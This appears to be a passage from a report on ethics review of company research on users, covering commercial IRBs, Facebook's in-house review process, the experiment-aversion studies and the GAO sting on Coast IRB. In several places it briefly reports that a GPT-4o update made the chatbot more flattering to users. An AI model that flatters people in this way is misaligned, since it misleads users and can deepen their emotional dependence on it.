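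Health research on phones resembles companies' user experiments more closely than university research does, because much of it falls outside both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules. *Expert Perspectives on Oversight for Unregulated mHealth Research (2020)*, in the *Journal of Law, Medicine & Ethics*, reports interviews with a varied group of experts on what researchers should do when no regulation covers them. The vast majority thought these researchers should seek independent oversight anyway, to get an objective judgment of each study, protect app users and keep ethical standards consistent. Some worried about burdening minimal-risk research and about the weaknesses of the current review system.

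The article concludes that existing research supports using IRBs even where no regulation requires them, and that IRBs need evidence-based improvements. This is probably the most direct expert support for the kind of voluntary review a platform might buy. But the advice was about health studies, whose researchers generally think of themselves as researchers. A product manager comparing two versions of a menu does not. The worry about burdening low-risk work also applies to most of what platforms test.

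### Companies that went looking for a board

23andMe, which sells DNA tests to consumers, was already doing what the experts advised a decade earlier. Young (2020), in *New Tech Research Raises Ethical Challenges for IRBs and Investigators*, spoke to staff at the company and at the board it hired. Around 2010, the company was planning a research program and wanted to give participants their individual genetic results, which the American Society of Human Genetics opposed at the time. 23andMe decided to follow the Common Rule whether or not it had federal money, and to rely on an outside board. Katie Huber, a research ethics consultant at the company, said high standards are easier to uphold from the start than to impose later.

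The company contacted several boards before it found one that suited it, Ethical & Independent Review Services (E&I) in Independence, Missouri. E&I's staff asked many questions about what the studies would look like and worked with the company to draft and revise the consent form. The improved form outlines in bold type what information the company will share with outsiders and defines more terms.

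They also worked on paradata, the information a website collects in the background during a survey, such as participants' location, their device and how quickly they click. Paradata can show that someone rushed through the questions late on a Friday night, which few participants would expect the researchers to know. 23andMe told Young that it did not use such data, but it was working out with E&I whether it ever should and how to explain it to participants. Platforms collect similar information all the time. A board that has thought through the question with one internet company should be quicker to raise it with the next, which is the benefit supporters of specialized boards have in mind.

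Both sides had reasons to speak well of the arrangement, and neither described a study that E&I had refused. Erica Heath, a partner at E&I, said the board discusses upcoming studies with the company and suggests solutions to design problems. This probably improves the studies, but it also means the board sometimes judges plans it helped write, and outsiders can't easily tell how often it would still reject one.

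Yuhan, Swain and colleagues (2026) interviewed people from eleven young companies that use AI to detect illness from the sound of a voice, for *The epistemic economy of vocal biomarker startups*. Nine of the companies had obtained ethics review, three of them from commercial or central boards. A Canadian company used one because it had no university affiliation. A British company used such boards for its American studies because a single approval covers every site. An American company used Western IRB, now part of WCG, as well as the boards of its academic partners.

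Two companies had sought no review of their own. One was using its software to screen workers' mental health as a mandatory part of occupational health checks. When the interviewer asked about ethics review, its representative replied, "So what's IRB?" The company planned to get a review later, through a university. The other, an Argentine company, had its own committee for consent forms and left ethics review to its partners.

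These interviews support the case for commercial boards in that a company with no university can evidently get its research reviewed. They also show that a voluntary system does not guarantee review. The workers in those health checks had no reviewer, although they needed one more than most of the volunteers in the other companies' studies because they could not easily refuse to take part. Review is probably less common across the industry than the nine out of eleven companies found here. Yuhan and colleagues approached 27 companies, and sixteen never replied. They also found the companies through an academic network that likely attracted the more conscientious ones.

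Yuhan and colleagues also suggest that the use of commercial boards may deserve scrutiny, since these boards offer expedited approval. Their interviews don't show whether the commercial reviews were any worse than the others. The American company that used Western IRB said its studies had sometimes been allowed to go ahead without participants' informed consent because they posed no significant risk. That is debatable for voice recordings, which can identify the speaker. The company did not say which of its boards had agreed to this.

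### What large technology companies send to commercial boards

The largest technology companies also hire commercial boards for some of their research. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used WCG for a trial of how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers recruited and paid the participants, who gave explicit consent. They asked the final group of 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, though some talked for less. Some typed, some spoke to a voice with a professional manner, and others spoke to a voice designed to be more emotionally engaging. The researchers also assigned each person to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

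People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial cannot show that heavy use caused the difference. WCG reviewed this trial, which tested whether a chatbot's manner changes people's emotions. That is much closer to the Facebook study than to a drug trial, so commercial boards are at least willing to review the kind of research that worries critics of platforms.

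Google has used Advarra several times. One study, WEAR-ME, collected blood tests, questionnaires and data from Fitbit or Pixel Watch devices to investigate metabolic health. Participants consented through Google's health research app. The same Advarra protocol number appears in *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers (2025)*, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent (2025)* and *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers (2026)*, so the three papers share one approval.

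Advarra also approved the stress study described in *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings (2025)*. Its participants were Google employees who agreed to wear Fitbit devices, and some also went through a virtual session meant to cause stress. Employees may find it awkward to turn down a request from their employer, so an outside reviewer is particularly useful in a study like this.

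Meta hired Advarra to review its research on a wristband that reads the electrical signals of the wrist muscles so that people can control a computer with small hand movements. Thousands of people recorded data at Meta's facilities or its contractors'. They signed a consent form that the board had reviewed, were paid and could stop at any time.

| Company | Study | Board | How people took part |
|---|---|---|---|
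| OpenAI, with the MIT Media Lab | Emotional effects of ChatGPT, 981 people | WCG | Recruited, paid, explicit consent |
| Google | WEAR-ME, metabolic health, 1,165 people | Advarra | Consent through an app |
| Google | Sleep, more than 10,000 Fitbit users | Advarra | Recruited volunteers, rewarded with a $25 store code |
| Google | Stress, 87 employees | Advarra | Informed consent, $50 store credit |
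| Meta | Muscle-sensing wristband, thousands of people | Advarra | Signed consent form, paid |

These examples do not show how often companies use an outside board, and companies review some research on people internally. *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress (2026)* tested a chatbot that helps people rethink stressful situations, with approval from the IRB of the technology company where the study took place. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents (2025)* reports review by an "IRB equivalent" committee at the researchers' own institute. Participants gave informed consent in both studies.

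The sleep study is the most encouraging example for anyone who wants platforms to use outside boards. According to *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data (2026)*, one aim of the study was to improve the Fitbit Sleep Score, a feature of a product that Google sells, and the participants were already Fitbit users. Google sent this study of its own customers to a commercial board, so a commercial purpose evidently does not prevent outside review.

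But the people in all of these studies knowingly volunteered, and the companies published the results. Companies have good reasons to get this kind of research reviewed. IFP notes that most prominent medical journals require IRB approval, and some health products will eventually need to satisfy a regulator. A live A/B test on ordinary users doesn't have to satisfy a journal or regulator, and none of the studies in the table is such a test. Companies might have these tests reviewed without announcing it, but they would have little reason to hide something that reflects well on them.

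*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports on OpenAI's work with MIT, which included a trial and an analysis of more than three million real ChatGPT conversations. Software searched the conversations for signs of loneliness or dependence and kept only the resulting labels, so no researcher read them. In introducing the two studies, the paper describes only the trial as IRB-approved. The difference is easier to defend in this case because the analysis observed people without changing what they saw, and so carried less risk than an experiment.

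Skipping outside ethics review is harder to defend when a company changes what people see. Phang and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 users and found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice feature were slightly more likely than others to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality. WCG, a commercial board, had reviewed the trial in which 981 volunteers used versions of GPT-4o with different manners. About a month after the results came out, OpenAI launched an update that made the same model more flattering. It had A/B tested the update on ordinary users, and none of the checks it described was an outside ethics review.

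## The case for review inside the company

Companies never disclose most of their user experiments, so usually only their own staff can check the ethics. Some scholars think review should stay largely in-house. This leaves the decision to people who know the product, with or without a few invited outsiders, and supporters doubt that a board designed for drug trials would do better.

### Calo's proposal

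*Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), by the law professor Ryan Calo, made the proposal that others have built on. Facebook had already run its emotional contagion experiment by then, but the public had not yet heard of it.

Calo worried that companies would exploit their customers. Companies know far more about their customers than customers know about them, and they also design the websites and shops customers use. Some banks, for example, used software to reorder customers' withdrawals so that they could charge more overdraft fees. Calo imagined a company learning when a dieter's willpower was weakest and advertising junk food at that moment. He pointed out that academics need an IRB's approval even for experiments meant to help people, while companies need nobody's approval even to profit at people's expense.

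He nevertheless thought university-style review would be a poor fit for companies, because they have to move fast, keep trade secrets and satisfy investors. Under his plan, the FTC, the Commerce Department or the industry itself would commission a report on the ethics of consumer research, much as the government had commissioned the Belmont Report. The report would set out broad principles without addressing particular technologies. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would then form a small committee of employees from different fields, such as law and engineering, with a set procedure for reviewing projects.

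The committee could quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers. It would look more closely at, say, a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. This rule handles the obvious cases well enough, but it depends on the company's intentions, and a well-meant change can still do harm. OpenAI based its flattering update partly on users' ratings, so its staff could honestly have described it as a change for users' benefit. Under Calo's rule, the committee might have approved it without a closer look.

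Calo also argued that a review committee could benefit companies by spotting public relations disasters before they happened. If the committee was robust and transparent enough, the FTC might offer the company a safe harbor, meaning some protection from enforcement. He thought the most important benefit was that a committee could make studying consumers for profit more legitimate. Avoiding bad publicity is a different goal from avoiding harm, though, since a test that takes a little money from many people may never reach a newspaper. Calo expected companies to find many ways to game the system and called his idea a thought experiment, not a panacea.

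### What companies have set up

Facebook later built something close to Calo's committee. It announced a new review process in October 2014, after the outcry over its experiment, and an employee, Molly Jackman, explained the process in *Research review at Facebook* (2016). New employees learn the company's rules on privacy and data access, and anyone who does research also takes a course on the review process. Before starting a study, an employee must propose it to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics.

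The lead decides how much review the study needs. Most studies test ordinary product changes, such as the size or color of a button, which the lead can approve quickly. Studies of a particular group of people, such as an age group, or of a deeply personal subject go to an extended review group of five people with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. The lead can send the group any other study too, and Jackman wrote that the company tended to send too many rather than too few. The group weighs the benefits to users, society and Facebook against the risks, including risks to vulnerable people. The research begins only when all five agree that the benefits are clear and that the researchers have dealt with the drawbacks.

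Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the US health system Geisinger, writes in her chapter of Selinger, Polonetsky and Tene's *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018) that Facebook also asks whether a study fits what people expect of the company, and that it sometimes consults outsiders. Before one study of trends among LGBT users, it asked groups representing LGBT people whether the research would be valuable and what data to collect. The outsiders only advised, however. Benton's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, notes that the review group's five members were all Facebook employees and that the company declined to name them.

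The group's rules were stricter than an IRB's in one respect, since an IRB needs only a majority vote. But an IRB must have a member with no other tie to the institution, and Facebook's group had none. Whether the process would have caught the emotional contagion study is also unclear. A lead would probably have sent it to the five if they saw it as research on people's emotions, but could have approved it as quickly as a new button if they saw it as a test of how to rank posts, which it also was. Jackman gave no figures on how many studies the group had reviewed, changed or turned down, so outsiders can't tell how strict it was in practice.

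Google set up a narrower kind of review around 2007. Employees planning an experiment fill in a checklist, which an "experiment council" of engineers reviews to make sure the test is well designed. The results then go to a discussion forum open to any employee. This is mainly quality control, but Meyer argues that it also matters ethically, because a badly designed test exposes people to risk without answering its question. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o support her argument, since they lacked the measurements that would have shown the model's flattery.

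Microsoft and the fitness tracker company Fitbit sent some research to outside IRBs and reviewed the rest themselves, according to the same chapter. These accounts are eight to ten years old, and the companies may well do things differently today. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since hired Advarra for its wristband research, so it sends at least some studies of volunteers for outside review. Meyer wrote in 2018 that very little was known about in-house review at companies, including how common it was.

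Meyer also noted that the decisions of companies' review boards, internal or external, are almost always advisory. Managers usually have the final say, as they do on other business decisions. This is a problem for both sides of the argument, because a commercial board can block a study only if its contract lets it, and her account suggests that few companies had agreed to that.

### Inside or outside

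In *Beyond the Common Rule* (2015), Jules Polonetsky, Omer Tene and Joseph Jerome of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, took up Calo's idea and asked where the boards should sit. They wanted the boards to cover more than experiments. A board might also review unexpected uses of personal data and products that treat some groups worse than others. They gave the example of a Boston app that used drivers' phones to detect potholes. It found more potholes in wealthy areas, where more people had smartphones, and could have steered repairs away from poorer areas. An IRB would not normally have reviewed the app, because nobody was running a study.

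The case for an internal board is mostly practical. Its members know what the company is trying to do, can see how one project fits with others, and can follow a project over time. If a chatbot's new personality seems harmless in a two-week test but some users grow dependent on it over six months, someone inside the company is more likely to notice. The company also doesn't have to show its plans for unreleased products to anyone else.

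An outside board would be more credible to the public, and small companies that could not staff their own could share one. But Polonetsky and colleagues feared that a few outside boards would be overwhelmed with requests, and that their members would judge each project without knowing the company's broader plans. They also doubted that outsiders would have time for continuing oversight.

Some of these worries are weaker for WCG and Advarra than for a new board. Both firms handle drug companies' confidential plans every day, so they can probably keep a technology company's plans secret too. They also review long trials at least once a year, although a year is a long time for a product that may change every week. The lack of context is harder to fix. A board that sees only the plan for one test can't know that another team at the company is about to change the same feature.

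Polonetsky and colleagues recommended that any new law allow both inside and outside boards but give more legal protection to companies that use outside ones. If someone later challenged a project as unfair, an outside board's approval would create a presumption in the company's favor, while an inside board's approval would count only as evidence. The law would also regulate who could sit on an inside board and require the board to keep detailed records that regulators could check.

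This is a sensible bargain, since companies would get more credit for review they control less. But it depends on a law that Congress has not passed, although a 2015 White House draft bill included similar boards. Without that law, a company that pays for outside review gives up speed and secrecy and gets little legal advantage over one that asks its own staff. Polonetsky and colleagues themselves expected large, established companies to prefer internal boards.

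### Meyer's defense of testing

Meyer's argument is mainly about experiments, but it affects what a board should worry about. Suppose a chief executive wants employees to save more through the company's retirement plan. She has a hunch that telling each of them how much colleagues of a similar age are saving would help. She could add this to everyone's letter on that hunch alone, and few people would object. She could also leave the letter as it is. But if she sends each version to half the staff to find out which works better, people may accuse her of experimenting on employees without their consent.

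Meyer calls this reaction a moral illusion in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, a 2015 blog post about an article she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris. Neither letter in the test would have been objectionable if everyone had received it, and nobody consents in any of the three cases. The main difference is that the test shows the chief executive which letter helps, while without it she is guessing.

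Meyer applies the same reasoning to Facebook. Before the emotional contagion study, some academics thought that friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives. Others thought that gloomy posts were the harmful ones, or that the News Feed had no real effect. Only Facebook could run a test large enough to answer the question, and telling users about it in advance would have spoiled the result. Meyer thinks there was a good case that Facebook would have treated users worse by ignoring the question than by testing it.

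Her argument covers only low-risk tests of how a company's own practices affect people, where the people in the test also stand to benefit from the results and asking for consent would ruin the test. If the practice itself is wrong, she thinks the company should drop it. Facebook, for example, should not test how well its feed can swing an election, because it should not be trying to swing elections.

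Meyer's chapter in the Selinger and colleagues handbook describes an ethically borderline experiment. Gary Loveman, who ran the casino company Caesars, suspected that gamblers could not tell a slot machine that kept 5% of their money from one that kept 7%. He put otherwise identical machines of both kinds on the casino floor, and customers played them equally often. Caesars then set all its machines to 7%, which earned it more than $300 million. Meyer argues that if a 7% machine is fair, learning by experiment that customers will tolerate it doesn't make it unfair. But she uses the case to show that not all company experiments serve customers.

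Customers lost far more after the test than during it, so a board that reviewed only the test would have missed most of their losses. OpenAI's flattering update also reached far more people at launch than in the A/B test. If a board reviews only experiments, a company can also avoid review by launching without a test, which is what Meyer wants to discourage. In-house reviewers could easily look at launches as well as tests. A commercial board could too, but only if the company hired it for more than research review. *Untangling research and practice*, an essay on the Facebook study, goes further and calls for an approach to ethics that does not separate companies' research from their other practices. The essay says that critics who focused on missing IRBs and consent forms had overlooked what upset people, including Facebook's everyday handling of what they saw.

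### Whether people really object to experiments

Meyer, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2019) tested Meyer's idea in 16 online studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Participants read a short story about someone in charge who chose policy A for everyone, chose policy B for everyone, or ran a randomized test of A against B. They rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Each participant saw only one version, as people normally do in real life.

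In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety steps. Participants gave an average of 3.93 to printing the steps on doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting them on posters. They gave 2.74 to a test that compared the two. The team then tried seven other settings, and these are the shares of participants who rated each decision inappropriate:

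| Setting | Policy A | Policy B | Test of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plan letters | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% |

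The average rating for the test was significantly lower in every setting except basic income. In four of the studies, 18% of participants who judged a test complained in their comments that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy made the same complaint, though nobody in those stories had given consent either. Doctors and other health workers reacted to the medical stories much as the public did.

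Critics have a simpler explanation: people object to an experiment because they object to one of the options being tested. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, give the example of an experiment that serves people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, even if none of them objects to experiments in general. The table fits this explanation quite well. In six of the seven rows, the share objecting to the test is smaller than the combined shares objecting to A and to B, and in the other row, on poverty, it is almost the same.

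The critics argue that the test should be compared with whichever policy each person likes less. The original data did not allow this directly, because each participant had rated only one option. The critics therefore paired ratings of A and B from different participants and took the lower rating in each pair. To make the pairs realistic, they used a new survey of 99 people to estimate how closely one person's ratings of the two policies tend to match. Across the seven settings, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the test averaged 3.48, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. Meyer's team objected to calling this the correction of an error and described it as an additional exercise that produced a different conclusion.

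The hospital story and a story about blood pressure drugs still showed the effect, but Dietvorst and colleagues thought the stories' wording caused it. In the hospital story, for instance, only the people who read about the test learned that the director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from some patients.

Meyer's team responded with a better design, in which each participant rated all three options. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reported five such experiments with 1,955 participants. In all but the one about self-driving cars, participants on average rated the test lower than even the policy they liked less. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the test but to neither policy, which answers the dessert argument for that group, though 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

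Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes seven studies she ran with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, with 5,200 participants in total. One copied an earlier study exactly and found the same effect. The other six changed the wording, the countries or the recruitment platforms, and did not find a general aversion to experiments. Even describing a policy change in the past tense instead of the present may affect how people see it, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*.

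Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six variations had changed many things at once, so nobody could tell which change had removed the effect. Some of the new measures did show aversion. Participants also had to judge several hospitals on six questions each, and may have stopped paying attention.

Some people probably dislike experiments in themselves, but how many depends heavily on how the experiment is described. The 2019 and 2020 studies did not involve news feeds or chatbots, so their results are only loosely relevant to platforms. Dietvorst and colleagues think OkCupid's experiment angered people because the company lied to users about their matches, which would have been just as objectionable if it had lied to all of them. A reviewer who asked whether each version would be acceptable if every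 user got it would have stopped that test without any theory about experiments, and would approve most headline tests.

### What Meyer wants from a review board

Meyer supports ethics review, though readers could easily take her for an opponent, and some did. After the New York Times article appeared, James Grimmelmann, the law professor who compared the participants' accounts of the Facebook study, worried that it would encourage companies to avoid IRBs. Calo objected that harmless A/B tests don't make every experiment acceptable, since companies sometimes experiment to squeeze money out of people. Meyer replied that the article took no position on review and that she had repeatedly supported it elsewhere. She thinks someone less invested than the researcher should look at the plans for any experiment on people who have not consented, and that researchers should tell the participants afterwards.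 In 2014 she and several colleagues wrote that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought such a review and told the participants afterwards.

She opposes applying the Common Rule to companies in its current form. Much of their research would fall outside it anyway, and companies could easily relabel the rest as quality improvement and keep it private, so the public would learn less. She also criticizes many existing IRBs. She thinks most of their members lack expertise in ethics and in the methods they review, and says that IRBs answer to almost nobody and rarely check what happens after they approve a study. Commercial boards have at least this last fault, since most of those in GAO's sample did not routinely visit clinics.

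She advises companies to experiment with something like the IRB process, ideally with a board that is not purely in-house. In the Selinger and colleagues handbook, she recommends bringing in ethicists as often as possible and finding some way to hear from ordinary users. Many Facebook users did not know that software had always chosen which posts they saw, so the emotional contagion experiment looked to them like a sudden intrusion. People inside the company may never have realized that anyone thought the feed was unfiltered. A single lay member may not feel able to speak up among experts, so she suggests surveys or focus groups as an alternative.

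Ideally, she would set up several kinds of corporate board with different rules, test them against each other and against having no board, and recommend whichever worked best. She did not expect anyone to do it. This is a pity, because a large platform is one of the few organizations that run enough experiments for a meaningful comparison, and commercial boards could use the results too.

### The weaknesses of in-house review

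An employee who reviews a colleague's experiment works for the same company and often has the same interest in the product's success. Meyer thinks outsiders are more likely to notice ethical problems and may feel freer to raise them, although she adds that a well-paid outsider also has something to lose. Company review boards often include people from the legal or communications departments, and their objections on legal or business grounds usually end a project. So an in-house board may have much more power to stop a study that could embarrass the company than one that would only harm users.

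The people who want to run a study also have a lot of influence over who reviews it. At Facebook, the employee described the project and the research lead decided whether it was routine. Jackman's assurance that leads sent too many studies to the extended group may be true, but nobody outside the company could check it. The lead knows the field and so probably understands the study better than a stranger would. But someone who spends all day with product tests may come to see a test of users' moods as just another product test. An outsider could check a random sample of the studies that leads had approved on their own, which would take little effort and show how often this happened.

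Simson Garfinkel makes the broadest objection. He argues that self-regulation rarely gives people much protection when the other side has far more power. In *Beyond IRBs* (2017), he points out that scientists largely regulated themselves in the 1950s and 1960s, and that their failure led to the Belmont Report and the Common Rule. He expects self-regulation to work even worse for research on large collections of personal data than it has for advertising and data collection.

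Facebook had trained reviewers and a standing committee, so supporters of in-house boards could fairly say that its process was more than a promise to behave well. But the process did not correct the imbalance of power between the company and its users. In 2016, users had no say in who sat on the extended review group and could not find out the members' names. Garfinkel's objection also applies to commercial boards that platforms hire voluntarily, since users would have no say in choosing those either.

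## The objection that a board cannot judge the client who pays it

A platform that hired a commercial board would choose the board and pay its fees. Critics think this conflict of interest makes such boards unfit to judge research. They developed the argument about drug trials, more than a decade before the public heard of the Facebook study, but it applies to platforms with few changes.

### How payment could affect a review

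Lemmens and Freedman (2000) compared commercial boards to administrative tribunals, which decide matters such as who gets a license. The law is strict about financial conflicts on these tribunals. A member who owned shares in an applicant company would normally have to step aside, even without proof that the shares had changed her vote. Lemmens and Freedman concluded that private review tends to breach this principle.

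*Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott, 2006) is a debate in a medical journal in which Emanuel defends for-profit boards and Lemmens and Elliott argue against them. Lemmens and Elliott answered their critics in a later letter, *Research Ethics Boards* (2006). Lemmens and Elliott's case has four steps.

1. The sponsor chooses the board and pays it, so the board is the sponsor's supplier.
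2. A sponsor that finds one board too strict can go to another, a practice known as board shopping.
3. A board that often refuses studies, or delays them with demands, will therefore lose business to boards that don't.
4. Regulators do little to correct this. US and Canadian rules let the sponsor pick its board, and anyone who can bring together five suitable people can start one.

The argument doesn't require any board member to be corrupt. Lemmens and Elliott pointed out that conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders can rarely tell whether money has influenced a decision. They also doubted that fear of lawsuits would make sponsors want strict reviews, because injured participants rarely sued, most cases ended in settlements with sealed records, and the cost was small compared with the profit from selling a drug sooner.

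The FDA looked into board shopping around the time of the debate. According to Lemmens and Elliott, it invited comments, heard mostly from the industry, and accepted the claim that the practice was not a serious problem. The comments are weak evidence for that claim, since a sponsor that had shopped for a board would have had no reason to write in.

Switzerland went further after a scandal in 1999. A research company near Basel had been recruiting asylum seekers and people from Eastern Europe for drug trials, using consent forms in languages they could not read. The company's director also ran the local branch of the commercial board that approved the trials. The Basel authorities then approved no commercial boards and gave each approved board exclusive jurisdiction, so that sponsors could not choose their own reviewer. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules.

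### Emanuel's reply

Emanuel answered that for-profit is a tax status, from which we can't infer the quality of a board's reviews. He argued that universities have conflicts of interest too. Their board members judge colleagues, their hospitals want the money and prestige that trials bring, and many of their boards charge drug companies fees similar to those of commercial boards.

Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, found a good deal of support for this objection in interviews with 46 people who ran or sat on boards at 34 US research institutions. One said drug companies send more studies to boards that work fast, and thought this benefited everyone as long as quality did not suffer. A co-chair said that when one researcher came in to explain his study, the meeting felt like a locker room. Almost all the interviewees believed commercial boards had financial conflicts, although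 those boards were their competitors.

University boards have conflicts of interest too, but a researcher whose university insists on its own board can't take a study elsewhere after a refusal. That board doesn't lose a customer by saying no, as a commercial board can. Lemmens and Elliott also replied that their complaint was never about tax status. They objected that the companies under review pay the board and can choose another, which would be equally true of a nonprofit board funded by the same fees.

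Emanuel admitted that nobody had compared the two kinds of board directly, so he relied on indirect signs of quality, most of which don't hold up. For example, he wrote that the federal regulator OHRP had asked Western IRB to re-review studies at universities where OHRP had suspended research, and he took this as a sign of confidence in the board. But Shamoo and Woeckner (2006) report in *Research Ethics Boards* that OHRP's director, Bernard Schwetz, told them the office had never asked Western IRB to do this for any institution.

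Emanuel also wrote that OHRP had never suspended a for-profit board. Schwetz confirmed this but said the office had never suspended a nonprofit board either. OHRP acts against institutions, not boards. The FDA had sent hundreds of warning letters to nonprofit boards and only one to a for-profit board, according to Emanuel, but there were far more nonprofit boards to warn. His stronger evidence was that four of the first eight organizations to win full accreditation were for-profit boards, though nobody has shown that accreditation improves reviews. He disclosed that Western IRB's president was his research collaborator.

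The critics' evidence was no better. One example was a board owned by the wife of a vice president at the company whose trials it approved. Another was a board that a clinic's owner had founded, with his business partner and his lawyer among its members. Both arrangements are appalling, but Emanuel was right that a few scandals at small boards are weak evidence about the large ones.

The most relevant allegation about a large board came from the magazine *Bloomberg Markets*, which reported that Western IRB had once reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor, using a panel made up mostly of substitute members. In *Research Ethics Boards*, the board's founder, Bowen (2006), disputed several other claims in the article and wrote that nobody at Western IRB was ever under pressure to change a decision. Outsiders could not determine which account was correct.

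Commercial boards kept growing during this debate, and even some of their critics came to terms with them. The ethicist Arthur Caplan had warned for years against paying businesses to review trials. *In clinical trials, for-profit review boards are taking over for hospitals* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that by 2016 he sat on the advisory board of the largest commercial board company and said he had no choice.

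### Separating the board from the business

Commercial boards' main defense is that the people who vote on studies do not sell the board's services. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, described how this worked at IRB Services, the Canadian commercial board on which they sat. The owners had no vote. The company paid outside experts for the time they spent on a study, whatever they decided, and gave them no share in its profits. Bowen described a similar separation at Western IRB.

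This defense works well against the cruder version of the objection, in which a board member approves a bad study to earn a bonus. It works less well against the four steps, because the company still depends on its clients and controls much of the board's work. It picks the members, writes the procedures, employs the staff who prepare the files and decides how much time everyone has.

Stephen Rosenfeld, who ran Western IRB for two years from 2008, told Coons, a trade journalist, that he thought board members were well-meaning and that the danger lay in what the company allowed them to consider. Questions about privacy, internet research or harm to groups often fall outside a strict reading of the regulations, and a company can save time by never sending them to its board. A board working for a platform would deal mostly with such questions.

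The separation may also have weakened since 2006. John Ennever, a former vice president at Western IRB, told The New York Times that a private equity firm laid off 30% of the staff after buying the company in 2012, and replaced outside members of the review panels with employees. The firm declined to comment. The newspaper's 2025 investigation is available on Swissinfo as *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*. An employee can still judge a study fairly, but has more to lose than an outside expert with another job.

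### The fake surgical gel

The best-known test of commercial boards is the GAO's undercover investigation, which Kutz (2009) described to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. His team invented a medical device company and a researcher with a forged medical license, and wrote a plan for testing a product meant to help women heal after surgery. The plan called for pouring a full liter of the product into the patient's abdomen. The team sent the plan to three commercial boards that it chose, as an impatient sponsor might well do, because their initial paperwork looked lighter than other boards'.

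Coast IRB, in Colorado Springs, approved the trial by seven votes to none, asking only for changes to make the consent form easier to read. The plan said the FDA had already cleared the device, but nobody at Coast checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. Nobody asked to see the animal studies the plan mentioned. The opening statements in the hearing record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), add that the board's chair voted for the trial without reading the whole plan.

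The other two boards noticed the problems. One asked for the results of the animal studies, and an employee later called the plan junk. The other voted unanimously to reject it, and a member with 15 years' experience said it was the riskiest plan he had seen there. The GAO then withdrew the plan from both.

These two boards also depended on fees from the companies they reviewed, so client payment does not prevent a board from refusing a dangerous study. That is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. But a sponsor needs only one approval and can shop around for it, so the standards of the most lenient board matter more than the average. A real company could have used Coast's approval to start operating on patients, even though the other two boards had refused.

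Coast advertised its speed. Its practice was to vote within 48 hours of a board receiving a plan, and it sent out a coupon for a free review. Over five years it had rejected one of 356 proposals, according to figures presented at the hearing, and its revenue had more than doubled since 2004, to $9.3 million in 2008. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist who spoke to Coons, explained that a low rejection rate proves little, because a careful board might have its staff fix each plan with the researchers before the members see it, and then approve everything.

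A board's claim that it often asks for changes is not reassuring either. Advarra told the Times that it recommends changes to the vast majority of the plans it reviews, but Coast also asked for changes to the fake gel trial.

Kutz's team also advertised a fictitious board that promised fast approval. The committee's chairman revealed that the board's president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. A real company asked the board to approve an extra clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired about its services. The first company's research coordinator later said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted it. This episode is the clearest support for the third step of the critics' argument, though only one company sent its plans.

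The test included no university boards, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better than one failure in three. Coast complained that the operation was illegal and that the GAO had singled it out, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009). But when the committee asked about the study five months after the approval, Coast's staff needed only a few hours to work out that it was a sham, which they could have done before the vote.

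The FDA had already sent Coast a warning letter in March 2008, as The Scientist's *FDA censures lax IRB* (2009) reported. After the hearing, Coast stopped reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and by late April 2009 it was closing (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*). Its clients could move to other boards, and they had a reason to because the FDA cared which board they used. A platform's board would have no regulator to fear, so a similar scandal might not ruin it.

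### Warnings about the Ketek trial

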